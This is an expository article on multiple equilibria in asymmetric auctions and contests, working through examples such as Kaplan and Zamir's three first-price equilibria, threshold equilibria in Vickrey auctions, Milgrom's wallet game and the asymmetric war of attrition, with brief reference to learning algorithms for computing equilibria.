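# Multiple equilibria in asymmetric auctions and contests, and what the convergence of learning algorithms shows about them

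## What does it mean for an auction to have several equilibria?

An auction is a procedure for selling an item in which the bids decide who gets it and what each bidder pays. Economists treat an auction as a game and predict its outcome by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of bidding strategies, one for each bidder, such that no bidder could do better by changing only her own. Many auctions have more than one equilibrium. If the bidders are unequal, for example because one usually values the item more than the other, the equilibria can differ in who wins and how much the seller earns, so the rules of the auction alone do not determine the outcome. In recent years researchers have had computer programs learn to bid by playing simulated auctions against each other, and in many auctions the programs repeatedly end at the same equilibrium. The question that connects the theory with these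 experiments is whether this agreement is evidence that learning favours one equilibrium over the others.

### Bidders, types and bid functions

The highest bidder wins in first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions, but the payments differ. In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, and in a second-price auction she pays the highest bid among the others. In an all-pay auction every bidder pays their own bid. In a procurement auction, suppliers make offers to a buyer, and low offers win.

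The all-pay auction is a kind of contest. In a contest, rivals spend money, time or effort to win a prize, and the losers do not get their spending back. In an example from the textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium*, two people each divide one unit of a resource between fighting and production, and whoever puts more into fighting takes everything the two produce. In other contests, extra spending only raises the chance of winning.

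A bidder usually knows what the item is worth to her (her value) but can only guess the other bidders' values. Her private information is called her type, which here is mostly her value. Her strategy is a bid function, which assigns a bid to every value she could have. It is a best response to the other bidders' strategies if no other bid function would give her a higher expected payoff against them. A Bayes–Nash equilibrium is a set of bid functions, one for each bidder, in which no bidder, whatever her type, can raise her expected payoff by changing her bid.

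Consider a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If one bidder always bids half her value, her bids are spread evenly between 0 and ½, so a rival who bids b (up to ½) wins with probability 2b. If the rival's value is v, his expected payoff is 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore a best response to an opponent who does the same, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid this way. With N bidders, the equilibrium bid is (N − 1)/N of a bidder's value. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Computation of Market Equilibria* (Kohring, 2024) uses this standard result to introduce the subject.

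That auction is symmetric, meaning that nothing distinguishes the bidders before it starts. In an asymmetric auction, the bidders differ beforehand, usually because their values come from different distributions. The strong bidder tends to have higher values than the weak bidder. Their equilibrium bid functions generally differ, so one has to solve for both together, and there may be several solutions. *Multiple Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions* (Kaplan and Zamir, 2011) works out a first-price auction with three equilibria, each with a different revenue for the seller.

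### A second-price auction with values 10 and 6

Several equilibria can arise even without private information. Suppose two bidders compete for an item in a second-price auction. The strong bidder values it at 10 and the weak bidder values it at 6, both know both values, and the strong bidder wins ties.

At the bids (10, 6), with the strong bidder's listed first, she wins, pays 6 and gains 4. Her own bid does not set her price, so any other bid of at least 6 would give her the same gain, and a lower bid would lose her the item. The weak bidder could win only by bidding above 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 6 to him. Neither can gain by changing only their own bid, so this is an equilibrium.

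The pair (0, 12) is also an equilibrium. The weak bidder wins, pays nothing and gains 6, which is the most he could get. The strong bidder could win only by bidding at least 12, and she would then pay 12 and lose 2, so she can't do better than bidding 0. In this equilibrium the seller receives nothing and the item goes to the person who values it less.

There are many others. The strong bidder wins in equilibrium whenever she bids at least 6 and at least as much as the weak bidder, and he bids no more than 10. The weak bidder wins in equilibrium whenever he bids at least 10 and she bids no more than 6. Four of these pairs show how freely the winner and the price can vary:

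| Strong bidder's bid | Weak bidder's bid | Winner | Price | Strong bidder's payoff | Weak bidder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | strong | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | strong | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | weak | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 12 | weak | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Auctions can have many equilibria because, as Milgrom and Mollner (2017) observe in *Equilibrium Selection in Auctions and High Stakes Games*, bidders in many auctions have a range of best responses. The winner of a second-price auction can raise her bid without limit and pay no more, and the loser of a first-price auction can lower his bid and still pay nothing. A bidder's choice among her best responses doesn't affect her own payoff, but it can matter a great deal to her rival. If the strong bidder bids 0, the weak bidder does equally well by bidding 7 or 12, but only a bid of 12 keeps the strong bidder out.

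The usual objection to (0, 12) as a prediction is that both bids are weakly dominated, meaning that for each of them some other bid never does worse and sometimes does better. For the strong bidder, 10 weakly dominates 0. If the weak bidder bids 3, for example, a bid of 10 wins her an item worth 10 at a price of 3, while 0 wins nothing, and 0 never does better than 10 whatever he bids. For the weak bidder, 6 weakly dominates 12. If the strong bidder bids 8, a bid of 12 wins at a loss of 2, while a bid of 6 loses the auction and pays nothing. If she bids less than 6, the two bids do equally well, and 12 never does better than 6 whatever she bids. In a second-price auction, bidding one's value weakly dominates every other bid, so (10, 6) is the only equilibrium here that contains no weakly dominated bid.

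The complaint is reasonable if the bidders are at all unsure of each other. The strong bidder has little reason to believe that her rival would stay in up to 12, and if she has the slightest doubt, 10 is the better bid. But an equilibrium takes the other bidder's action as given, and if she has learned from years of experience that he always bids 12, she loses nothing by staying at 0. Similar equilibria exist when bidders don't know each other's values. *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction* (Blume, Heidhues and colleagues, 2006) describes a family of them for second-price auctions with three or more bidders and private values. Each has a threshold. For example, if values run from 0 to 1, the threshold could be 0.5. Every bidder whose value is above 0.5 bids that value. If her value is below 0.5, one designated bidder bids 0.5, while any other bidder bids zero, so when every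 value is low the designated bidder gets the item for free. No bidder would regret her bid even after learning all the values. These equilibria exist even if all the values come from the same distribution, in which case the asymmetry lies entirely in how the bidders behave.

In a first-price auction, ruling out weakly dominated bids can eliminate every equilibrium. If the same two bidders meet in one, the equilibria are the pairs in which both bid the same amount, anywhere from 6 to 10, and the strong bidder wins at that price. The weak bidder always bids at least his value, which is weakly dominated because winning with such a bid can never earn him anything. *Nash Equilibrium* avoids this problem by allowing bids only in small steps, such as cents. Both bidders then bid 5.99, neither bid is dominated, and the outcome is almost the same as that of (10, 6) in the second-price auction.

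### Four separate tasks

Research on equilibria may involve proving that one exists, computing one, refining the set, or explaining which one players reach. Success at one of these tasks is easy to mistake for success at another.

An existence proof shows that a game has at least one equilibrium, but not how many it has. Nash's theorem, which Osborne (2005) sets out in *Strategic and extensive games*, covers every game with finitely many players and actions, provided the players may randomise. Existence is harder to prove for auctions, because bids can vary continuously and a bidder's payoff jumps when their bid passes the rival's and wins the item. Kohring cites a 2001 proof by the economist Susan Athey that covers several kinds of auction in which bidders with higher values never bid less. In one of Osborne's examples, two players receive 1 each if both choose B, 2 each if both choose C,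 and nothing if their choices differ. This game has three equilibria: both choose B, both choose C, or each chooses B with probability ⅔. Nash's theorem applies to the game but doesn't show which of the three to expect.

An equilibrium can be hard to compute even when it is known to exist. Even for finite games with two players, the problem is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems in that class. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2011) develops a method that alters the payoffs until the game is trivial to solve, then gradually reverses the alteration while tracking the solution. The method always finds at least one equilibrium and may find more. If a game has several, the one it finds first depends on the path the computation follows, and a different initial alteration might lead to a different one. The method's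 output is therefore poor evidence about what bidders would do.

A refinement rules out some equilibria by adding a requirement that they don't meet. The simplest refinement excludes weakly dominated bids, which removes (0, 12) from the second-price example. The requirement reflects an analyst's judgement about which bids are reasonable, and it need not describe anything that happens among the bidders.

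To explain which equilibrium players reach, one has to describe how they get there. Osborne gives the standard picture of equilibrium as a steady state, in which individuals from large populations meet at random, period after period, to play the same game. If play settles down, everyone knows from experience what the others do, so everyone's action must be a best response. But nothing in this picture implies that play will settle, or that it will settle at (10, 6) rather than (0, 12). For some games, it is even impossible to construct a dynamic whose only long-run resting states are the equilibria, and *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) extends this result to approximate equilibria.

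### Learning and utility loss

A learning dynamic is a rule by which players repeatedly adjust their strategies in response to payoffs. Under best-response dynamics, each player switches to a best response to what the others did last. Under fictitious play, she responds to how often they have taken each action in the past. Under gradient ascent, she shifts her strategy a small step in the direction that raises her expected payoff fastest. Neural pseudogradient ascent (NPGA), the method at the centre of Kohring's dissertation, is a form of gradient ascent. It represents each bid function with a neural network and estimates the direction by making small random changes to the network and simulating many auctions with each change.

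The same dynamic can lead from the same starting bids to different equilibria, depending on how bidders choose among equally good bids. Suppose the 10-and-6 auction starts at the bids (3, 4) and the bidders take turns choosing best responses, the strong bidder first. Any bid of at least 4 is a best response for her. If she picks 10, the weak bidder has no profitable response, so play stops and she wins at a price of 4. If she picks 5, he can profit by outbidding her, and any bid above 5 is a best response for him. If he picks 20, play stops and he wins at a price of 5.

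Simulations seldom land exactly on an equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of near misses. The usual one is utility loss: how much a bidder could gain, given the others' current strategies, by switching to a best response. Write β for the whole set of bid functions, βᵢ for bidder i's own, β₋ᵢ for everyone else's and uᵢ for her expected payoff. Her loss is

ℓᵢ(β) = sup uᵢ(β′ᵢ, β₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(βᵢ, β₋ᵢ),

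where "sup" stands for the highest payoff that the alternatives β′ᵢ reach or come arbitrarily close to. If no bidder's loss exceeds a number ε, the strategies form an ε-equilibrium, or approximate equilibrium. An exact equilibrium is the case ε = 0. Every set of strategies is an ε-equilibrium for some ε, as Pieroth and Sandholm (2024) note in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, so the phrase means little until someone attaches a number to it.

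The size of the loss also depends on when one measures it. The ex ante loss averages over all the values a bidder might have, while the ex interim loss applies to a bidder who already knows her value. Suppose a bidder in the first-price auction with values between 0 and 1 correctly bids half her value, except that she bids nothing when her value exceeds 0.99. Her ex ante loss is only about 0.005 because such values are rare, but at a value of 1 she forgoes an expected payoff of 0.5.

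In practice the loss has to be estimated, because nobody can try every alternative bid function. Kohring tests a grid of alternative bids against simulated opponents. A grid can miss a profitable bid, since payoffs jump where one bid overtakes another. Pieroth and Sandholm therefore derive bounds on how much such a search can miss, provided that bids rise neither too steeply nor too slowly with value.

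A small loss, properly measured, shows that each bidder is close to best responding to the others' current play, but the bids themselves may still be far from an equilibrium. Payoffs are often flat near their peak. In the same first-price auction, bidding 0.05 less than half one's value lowers the payoff by only 0.005. In other games the gap can be far wider, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that payoffs in an approximate equilibrium may be very different from those in the true one. Suppose one player chooses Up or Down and the other Left or Right. Up with Left pays each of them 1, Up with Right pays nothing, Down with Left pays 1.01 to the first player and 1 to the second, and Down with Right pays each of them 500. The only equilibrium is Down with Right. Yet at Up with Left the first player could gain only 0.01 by switching and the second could gain nothing, so that outcome would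 pass a test that tolerates losses of 0.01. Blum and colleagues show more generally that an approximate equilibrium may have no exact equilibrium near it.

*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) studies stability conditions under which every approximate equilibrium lies within a set distance of an exact one, and a stronger version under which all approximate equilibria lie close to the same exact one. An auction with two widely separated equilibria cannot satisfy the stronger version, however small the permitted loss, because each exact equilibrium also counts as an approximate one. In the 10-and-6 auction, the utility loss is zero at both (10, 6) and (0, 12), but the seller earns 6 at the first and nothing at the second.

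## How can bids that never win create extra equilibria?

A bidder who is certain to lose a first-price auction has no reason to prefer one losing bid to another, but the winner still has to outbid him. So the first-price version of the 10-and-6 auction can end at any price from 6 to 10.

With private values the effect is less obvious. The strong bidder doesn't know her rival's bid, only how likely he is to bid below any given amount. If she lowers her bid, she pays less when she wins but wins less often, and how much less often depends on what the rival bids when his value is low. At those values he loses anyway, so he might as well bid just below her. If he does, even a small cut in her bid would make her lose much more often, so she is better off not lowering it.

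### Three equilibria of one auction

Kaplan and Zamir's example is a first-price auction with no minimum bid. The weak bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 5, and the strong bidder's anywhere between 6 and 7. Researchers have since tested learning algorithms on this auction.

Equilibrium 1 is the only one in which nobody bids above their own value. Its lowest winning bid is 3. If the weak bidder bids his value whenever it is low, a strong bidder with value 6 who bids b wins with probability b/5. His expected profit is b(6 − b)/5, which is largest at b = 3. Weak types with values up to 3 bid their values and lose. Bids above 3 rise with the bidder's value, and both bidders bid 4⅓ at their highest values.

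In Equilibrium 2, a strong bidder with value v bids v/2 + 1, so her bids run from 4 to 4.5. The weak bidder bids v/2 + 2 if his value is above 4, and v/4 + 3 otherwise. A weak bidder with a value below 4 therefore bids more than the item is worth to him. He bids 3.5 when his value is 2, and 3 when it is 0. These bids never win, because the strong bidder always bids at least 4.

The weak bidder faces a strong bidder whose bids are uniformly distributed between 4 and 4.5, so a bid of b in that range wins with probability 2b − 8. If his value v is above 4, his expected payoff is (2b − 8)(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2 + 2. If v is below 4, he could win only by bidding more than 4, at a loss, and any bid of 4 or less earns him zero.

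If the strong bidder has value v and bids b between 4 and 4.5, she beats every weak type with a value below 2b − 4. Her expected payoff is (2b − 4)(v − b)/5, which is highest at b = v/2 + 1. A bid between 3 and 4 beats only the weak types with values below 4(b − 3), so her expected payoff is 4(b − 3)(v − b)/5. This increases until b = (v + 3)/2, which is at least 4.5 for every value she can have, so she would gain by raising any bid below 4 to 4.

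This last step depends on the losing bids. A strong bidder with value 6 bids 4, wins four times in five and earns 1.6 on average. The losing types bid between 3 and 4, so a bid of 3 would never win, and a bid of 3.5 would earn her only 1 on average. If the losing types bid their values instead, she could drop to 3, still win three times in five, and earn 1.8 on average.

In Equilibrium 3, the strong bidder always bids 5 and the weak bidder bids v/5 + 4, where v is his value. The weak bidder never wins, and he could win only by paying more than 5 for something worth at most 5 to him. If the strong bidder bids b between 4 and 5, she wins with probability b − 4, so her expected payoff is (b − 4)(v − b), where v is now her value. This payoff increases with b up to b = 5, where she wins for certain and has no reason to bid more.

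| | Lowest winning bid | Highest bid | Weak bidder's chance of winning | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium 1 | 3 | 4.33 | 0.133 | 3.99 |
| Equilibrium 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.27 |
| Equilibrium 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Higher losing bids raise the seller's revenue and lower both bidders' payoffs. A strong bidder with value 7 earns 2.67 in Equilibrium 1, 2.5 in Equilibrium 2 and 2 in Equilibrium 3. A weak bidder with value 5 earns 0.67, 0.5 and 0 in the same equilibria. The weak bidder's bids at low values hurt him when his value is high, because the strong bidder responds to them by bidding more. He can't avoid this loss by changing his own bid function, because in equilibrium he takes the strong bidder's function as given.

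These bid functions contain far more overbidding than the outcomes need. In Equilibrium 2, the strong bidder with value 6 expects 1.6, so a lower bid b tempts her only if the weak bidder bids below b with a probability above 1.6/(6 − b). If he bids truthfully at low values, that probability is b/5, which is high enough to tempt her only when b is between 2 and 4. Weak types with values up to 2 can therefore bid their values, while a type with a value v between 2 and 4 has to bid at least 6 − 8/v, which is 3⅓ at a value of 3. The largest excess over value needed is about 0.34. Strong bidders with higher values have more to lose from winning less often, so if value 6 isn't tempted, no higher value is. By the same calculation, the outcome of Equilibrium 3 requires some weak types to bid about 1.53 above their values. Many sets of bid functions, some quite unlike each other, can therefore produce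 the same winner and the same price every time.

### From a minimum bid to a continuum

Equilibria 2 and 3 look like the results of an auction with a minimum bid. If the minimum is 4, weak bidders with values below 4 stay out, and the strong bidder can't bid below 4. If the seller then drops the minimum but those weak bidders start bidding just under 4, the strong bidder's position hardly changes. She is now allowed to bid less than 4, but she would lose too often if she did.

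Kaplan and Zamir generalise this. They call an equilibrium standard if nobody makes an acceptable bid (one that meets the minimum) above their own value. Their Proposition 1 shows how to turn a standard equilibrium with a minimum bid m into a non-standard one with a lower minimum, or with none. The new equilibrium has the same winner and price as the old one for every combination of values. The only condition is that m lies strictly between the smallest and the largest of the bidders' lowest possible values, which here are 0 and 6.

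The construction leaves the bids of all types with values of at least m alone. A type of bidder i with a lower value v bids

m − ε + ε·Fᵢ(v)/Fᵢ(m),

where Fᵢ(v) is the probability that bidder i's value is below v. This spreads the losing bids evenly over a band of width ε just under m. If they all sat exactly at m, a tie might leave the item with someone who values it at less than the price. When the strong bidder bids b inside the band, her expected payoff is proportional to (b − m + ε)(v − b). Its slope is v − 2b + m − ε, which stays positive all the way up to m provided that ε is smaller than v − m. A band narrower than 6 − m therefore keeps every strong type at m or above. Equilibrium 2 is this construction with m = 4 and ε = 1. Equilibrium 3 has m = 5 and ε = 1, the widest band that still works.

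Nothing restricts m to whole numbers, so the three equilibria belong to a continuum. Let v₁(b) and v₂(b) be the values at which the weak and the strong bidder bid b. The strong bidder maximises her chance of winning, v₁(b)/5, times her margin, and the weak bidder's chance of winning is v₂(b) − 6. Setting the slope of each payoff to zero gives

v₁′(b)·(v₂(b) − b) = v₁(b) and v₂′(b)·(v₁(b) − b) = v₂(b) − 6.

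Adding the two equations shows that v₁v₂ − b(v₁ + v₂ − 6) does not change with b. At the lowest winning bid, b = m, the weak bidder's value is m and the strong bidder's is 6, so the constant is m(6 − m). At the highest bid their values are 5 and 7, which makes that bid

(35 − 6m + m²)/6.

The formula gives 4⅓, 4.5 and 5 for m = 3, 4 and 5, as in the table, and any other m between 3 and 5 gives another equilibrium. With m = 4.5, for example, the winning bids run from 4.5 to 4.71. Solving the equations numerically shows that the weak bidder wins about 6% of the time and the seller's expected revenue is about 4.59.

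A minimum below 3 makes no difference, because the strong bidder wouldn't bid below 3 anyway, so the outcome is the same as in Equilibrium 1. If m is 5 or more, the weak bidder never wins and the strong bidder bids m. With m = 5.5, the seller receives 5.5 every time, even though she has set no minimum bid and the only rival values the item at no more than 5. These equilibria exist only for m below 6, because at 6 a strong bidder with the lowest value would have nothing to gain. Expected revenue in this auction can therefore be anything from 3.99 to almost 6.

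Kaplan and Zamir point out that the three revenues are consistent with the revenue equivalence theorem, since the item goes to different people. For m between 5 and 6, the strong bidder always wins, but revenue still varies. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which also requires each bidder's lowest type to earn the same in both cases. A strong bidder with value 6 earns 1 when m = 5 but 0.5 when m = 5.5.

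Their Proposition 4 is the converse, that every non-standard equilibrium has the same winners and prices as a standard equilibrium with a higher minimum bid, equal to the highest bid that anyone makes above their value. Kaplan and Zamir (2014), in *Advances in Auctions*, state a theorem of Bernard Lebrun with the assumption that nobody bids above their value. By that theorem, each minimum bid here has only one standard equilibrium, so m determines who wins and at what price, and no outcomes exist outside the family.

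With two bidders, a non-standard equilibrium always earns the seller more than the standard one, because raising a minimum bid that already constrains the bidders raises both bid functions. Kaplan and Zamir take a non-standard equilibrium as a sign that the seller has set the minimum too low. In the example, a minimum just under 6 would guarantee the seller almost 6, whatever the weak bidder did. A minimum of 4 would rule out Equilibrium 1 but not Equilibrium 3, since an equilibrium of this kind remains possible under any minimum below its own m.

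### Why the lowest values have to differ

Symmetric first-price auctions have no non-standard equilibria. Suppose a bidder with value v bids b > v and never wins. Then at least one other bidder must always bid b or more, so the item never sells for less than b. But in a symmetric auction any bidder's value can be as low as v, and sometimes all the values are below b. The winner then pays more than the item is worth to them and would do better to bid their value, which cannot happen in equilibrium.

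The argument requires only that the bidders have the same lowest possible value. It would therefore also apply to an asymmetric auction in which the weak bidder's value lay between 0 and 5 and the strong bidder's between 0 and 7. Extra equilibria exist only if some bidder's value never falls below the losing bids.

The outcome changes only if that bidder also lacks a close competitor. In another of Kaplan and Zamir's examples, two bidders have values between 1 and 2, a third has values between 0 and ½, and the minimum bid is 1. The two strong bidders each bid (v + 1)/2, and the third always bids 1, which is at least twice his value. This equilibrium counts as non-standard, but the third bidder's bid doesn't affect the other two, because competition between them already keeps the price above 1.

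### Second-price auctions with private values

Unlike first-price auctions, second-price auctions (Vickrey auctions of a single item) can have several equilibria even when the bidders are identical before they learn their values. Blume and Heidhues (2004), in *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction*, characterise all the Nash equilibria for three or more bidders with independent private values. The later paper by Blume and colleagues extends the result to several identical items, assuming that every value between zero and some maximum is possible.

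Almost all of the single-item equilibria are the threshold equilibria described earlier, in which a designated bidder keeps the others out at low values. With a threshold of zero, everyone always bids their true value. In the only other equilibria, one bidder always bids at least the maximum value and everyone else always bids zero, so she always gets the item for free.

Deviating from truthful bidding therefore lowers the seller's revenue here but raises it in Kaplan and Zamir's auction. With three bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, truthful bidding brings in 0.5 on average and a threshold of 0.5 brings in about 0.47. If one bidder always bids 1 and the others always bid zero, the seller gets nothing.

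Two bidders can support equilibria that three cannot. Suppose both bid truthfully except when their values lie between 0.3 and 0.6, where bidder A bids 0.6 and bidder B bids 0.3. Neither ever faces a rival bid strictly between 0.3 and 0.6, so neither loses anything by misreporting a value in that gap. Blume and colleagues show that two bidders can have any number of such gaps. A third bidder, C, rules them out. When A's value is below 0.3, B and C may both have values inside the gap, and each wants to outbid the other. Their bids fill the gap, so A, who bids 0.6 when the item is worth 0.4 to her, may now have to pay 0.5. A gap that runs from zero up to a threshold still survives, because one designated bidder bids the threshold at every lower value and the others therefore cannot win by bidding below it.

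With three or more bidders, any positive reserve price (a minimum price set by the seller) leaves truthful bidding as the only equilibrium. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the reserve is 0.1. A designated bidder with a value of 0.05 now stays out, because she would have to pay at least 0.1 for the item. The others can then win at prices below 0.5, so they start to bid truthfully, and she could then lose money by bidding 0.5 when her value is, say, 0.2. The same reserve would not affect two bidders with a gap between 0.3 and 0.6. A small reserve also changes nothing in Kaplan and Zamir's first-price auction, where the seller would need a reserve of 6 to remove every extra equilibrium.

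The threshold equilibria remain equilibria under any change in the distributions of values, whereas Kaplan and Zamir's bids are best responses only to particular distributions. But the threshold equilibria require the designated bidder to take part. If she doesn't, the others can win when their values are below the threshold, so they no longer want to bid zero.

### The objection that overbidding is dominated

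Most work on first-price auctions excludes these extra equilibria by assumption. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025), for instance, considers only equilibria in which nobody bids above their value, because overbidding is weakly dominated. In Equilibrium 2, a weak bidder with value 0 who bids 3 risks losing 3 and can gain nothing.

Bidding one's value in a first-price auction is also weakly dominated, and in Equilibrium 1 as Kaplan and Zamir write it, the weak bidder does this at every value up to 3. But the outcome of Equilibrium 1 doesn't depend on these bids. The weak bidder could bid as little as 1.5 at value 2, with similar reductions at other values below 3, and the strong bidder would still not bid below 3. The objection still separates Equilibrium 1 from the rest, because every outcome with m above 3 needs some type to bid above its value.

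Kaplan and Zamir accept that ruling out overbidding amounts to eliminating weakly dominated strategies. But they reply that many experiments have found that people do not always avoid such strategies, so theorists should be more careful with the assumption when bidders are asymmetric. Laboratory second-price auctions partly support them. People bid above their values more often than below, and they overbid more when the resulting losses are small. In Equilibrium 2, overbidding costs nothing as long as the strong bidder keeps to her strategy.

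Evidence that people sometimes overbid falls well short of showing that they would reach one of these equilibria. The losing bids have to be high enough, over the right range of values, and the strong bidder has to know that they are. If the seller announces only the winning bid, a strong bidder who nearly always wins will seldom see a losing one. Overbidding is also safe only if the strong bidder never bids too low. If she once bids 2.9, the weak bidder with value 0 wins and pays 3. With the smallest overbids that support the outcome of Equilibrium 2, the most he could lose is about 0.34, and for m only slightly above 3 the risk almost disappears. The outcomes close to Equilibrium 1 are therefore much more plausible than those in which the seller gets 5 or more.

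In second-price auctions, the objection that these equilibria use dominated strategies also depends on bidding being free. Blume and colleagues mention work by Tan and Yilankaya on auctions with participation costs, where some asymmetric equilibria contain no dominated strategies. A bidder who expects an aggressive rival saves the cost by staying out, so staying out is no longer dominated.

### Common values

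The objection fails altogether in some auctions where the bidders don't know what the item is worth. In *Rational Expectations, Information Acquisition, and Competitive Bidding*, Milgrom (1981) found a continuum of equilibria in second-price auctions with two bidders and a common value. The item is worth the same to both bidders, but each has only part of the information about its value. In the simplest case, often called the wallet game, bidder 1 knows the amount x₁ in her wallet, bidder 2 knows the amount x₂ in his, and they bid for the total, x₁ + x₂.

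Choose any continuous, increasing function h that runs from zero upwards without limit, and let the bids be

b₁(x₁) = x₁ + h(x₁) and b₂(x₂) = x₂ + h⁻¹(x₂),

where h⁻¹ is the inverse of h. If bidder 1 wins, she pays x₂ + h⁻¹(x₂) for something worth x₁ + x₂, so her profit is x₁ − h⁻¹(x₂). That is positive exactly when x₂ is below h(x₁). Her bid equals the one that bidder 2 makes at x₂ = h(x₁), so she wins in precisely the cases where winning is profitable and could not do better. The same reasoning applies to bidder 2. Since h was arbitrary, there are as many equilibria as there are functions of this kind.

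If h(x) = x, each bidder bids twice the amount in their own wallet, which is the symmetric equilibrium. If h(x) = 4x, bidder 1 bids 5x₁ and bidder 2 bids 1.25x₂. With amounts uniform between 0 and 1, bidder 1 then wins seven times in eight, and the seller's revenue falls from 0.67 to 0.57. Because bidder 1 bids so aggressively, bidder 2 wins only when her wallet is nearly empty, so he is right to be cautious.

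Some of bidder 1's bids in that equilibrium are dominated. For example, when she has 1 in her wallet, she bids 5 for a total of at most 2. But she can cap her bid at x₁ + 1, the most the item could be worth, without changing who wins or what anyone pays. With this cap, no bid in the equilibrium is weakly dominated, because any bid between x₁ and x₁ + 1 could be optimal, depending on how bidder 2's bids vary with the amount in his wallet. Eliminating dominated bids therefore leaves one equilibrium when the bidders know their own values, but a continuum in the wallet game.

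A small advantage for one bidder eliminates Milgrom's family of equilibria. Suppose bidder 1 values the total at K more than bidder 2 does. In an equilibrium with continuous, increasing bid functions in which each bidder sometimes wins, there are amounts x₁ and x₂ at which their bids coincide. That common bid would have to equal x₁ + x₂ + K for her and x₁ + x₂ for him, which is impossible however small K is. *Almost common value auctions and discontinuous equilibria* constructs other equilibria, in which each bid function has one jump. In these equilibria, the advantaged bidder does not always win, and she may pay a much higher price.

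## Why can contests in which losers also pay have several equilibria?

Some contests in which everybody pays have only one equilibrium, but many have a continuum. This may be surprising, because Kaplan and Zamir's extra equilibria depend on losing bids being free. If losers had to pay, a weak bidder with value 0 would not bid 3.

In a war of attrition, two rivals each pay a cost for as long as both stay in, and whoever quits first loses the prize. Standard examples are animals fighting over territory and firms holding out in a declining industry. The contest is a second-price all-pay auction in which each rival's bid is the time at which it plans to quit. The higher bid wins, and both rivals pay the lower one.

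Suppose the prize is worth 10 to the strong bidder and 6 to the weak bidder, both know this, and waiting costs each of them 1 per unit of time. If the weak bidder plans never to quit, the strong bidder can only lose by waiting, so she quits at once and he gets the prize for nothing. This is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse, in which she plans never to quit and he quits at once. In both cases, the bidder who plans never to quit pays nothing because the rival quits at once, much as the weak bidder's bid of 12 cost him nothing in the second-price auction.

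In another equilibrium, both bidders quit at random times. The prize is worth 6 to the weak bidder, so he is willing to keep waiting only if the strong bidder quits at a rate of 1/6 per unit of time. She is willing to keep waiting if he quits at a rate of only 1/10. He therefore wins five times in eight, although he values the prize less. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, recalls that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson found this result troubling and suggested that the weaker player should concede immediately.

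### One free constant

When values are private, the rival sometimes has a high value and tests the threat to hold out, so waiting is costly for both sides. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) prove in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* that there is still a continuum of equilibria.

Let y₁(t) and y₂(t) be the values at which bidders 1 and 2 quit at time t. Bidder i's value has distribution Fᵢ and density fᵢ. If both are still in at time t, bidder 2 quits during the next instant dt with probability y₂′f₂(y₂)/(1 − F₂(y₂)) times dt. By waiting that long, bidder 1 gains her value times this probability and pays dt. The type that quits at t must be indifferent, and the same goes for bidder 2, so

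y₁·y₂′·f₂(y₂)/(1 − F₂(y₂)) = 1 and y₂·y₁′·f₁(y₁)/(1 − F₁(y₁)) = 1.

Dividing one condition by the other eliminates time and leaves a single equation that links y₁ to y₂:

f₂(y₂)dy₂ / [y₂(1 − F₂(y₂))] = f₁(y₁)dy₁ / [y₁(1 − F₁(y₁))].

Integrating both sides introduces a constant, and nothing in the game determines it.

The simplest case is one that Riley had published in 1980. Both values are exponential with rate 1, which means that a value exceeds v with probability e^(−v) and averages 1. The ratio f/(1 − F) is then 1 everywhere, so the equation reduces to dy₂/y₂ = dy₁/y₁. Its solutions are y₁ = Ky₂ for any positive K. Putting this back into the first-order conditions gives the bids

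b₁(v) = v²/(2K) and b₂(v) = Kv²/2.

These solutions satisfy both conditions. Bidder 1 quits at time t if her value is y₁ = √(2Kt), and bidder 2 quits if his is y₂ = √(2t/K). Multiplying y₁ by the derivative of y₂ gives 1, as the first condition requires, and multiplying y₂ by the derivative of y₁ also gives 1, as the second requires. Every solution has y₁ = y₂ = 0 at the start, so requiring the lowest types to quit immediately does not determine K.

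| K | Bidder 1's bid | Bidder 2's bid | Bidder 1's chance of winning | Total spent by both | Bidder 1's expected payoff | Bidder 2's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v²/2 | v²/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | v²/8 | 2v² | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | v²/18 | 4.5v² | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If K is 4, bidder 2 is prepared to wait 18 units of time for a prize worth 3 to him. At each moment before then, bidder 1 is likely enough to quit soon that waiting a little longer is worthwhile, and bidder 2 cannot recover what he has already spent. Bidder 1 quits early because she expects him to hold out.

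These bids are each bidder's only best response, unlike the overbids in Kaplan and Zamir's auction. Bidder 1 gains by waiting until her planned quitting time and loses by waiting longer. Nalebuff and Riley show that the same is true throughout their family of equilibria, so none of these bids is weakly dominated, and the usual argument against overbidding doesn't rule any of them out. The aggressive side has many equally good bids only in the limit, where it never quits and the other side always concedes.

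Nalebuff and Riley suggest that two types of bird could both benefit from such asymmetry if each defended one part of the trees aggressively and conceded the other, since they would fight less. With exponentially distributed values, they would gain nothing on average, because the benefit of fighting less would be exactly offset by the prize going more often to the bird that valued it less. With values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, they would gain, because their combined expected payoff is 1/3 in the symmetric equilibrium and approaches 1/2 as one side becomes increasingly aggressive.

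An asymmetric equilibrium also requires the contestants to know which of them will be aggressive. A visible difference such as age is enough, even if it doesn't affect payoffs. If the contestants come from one population and nothing distinguishes them, only the symmetric equilibrium is possible.

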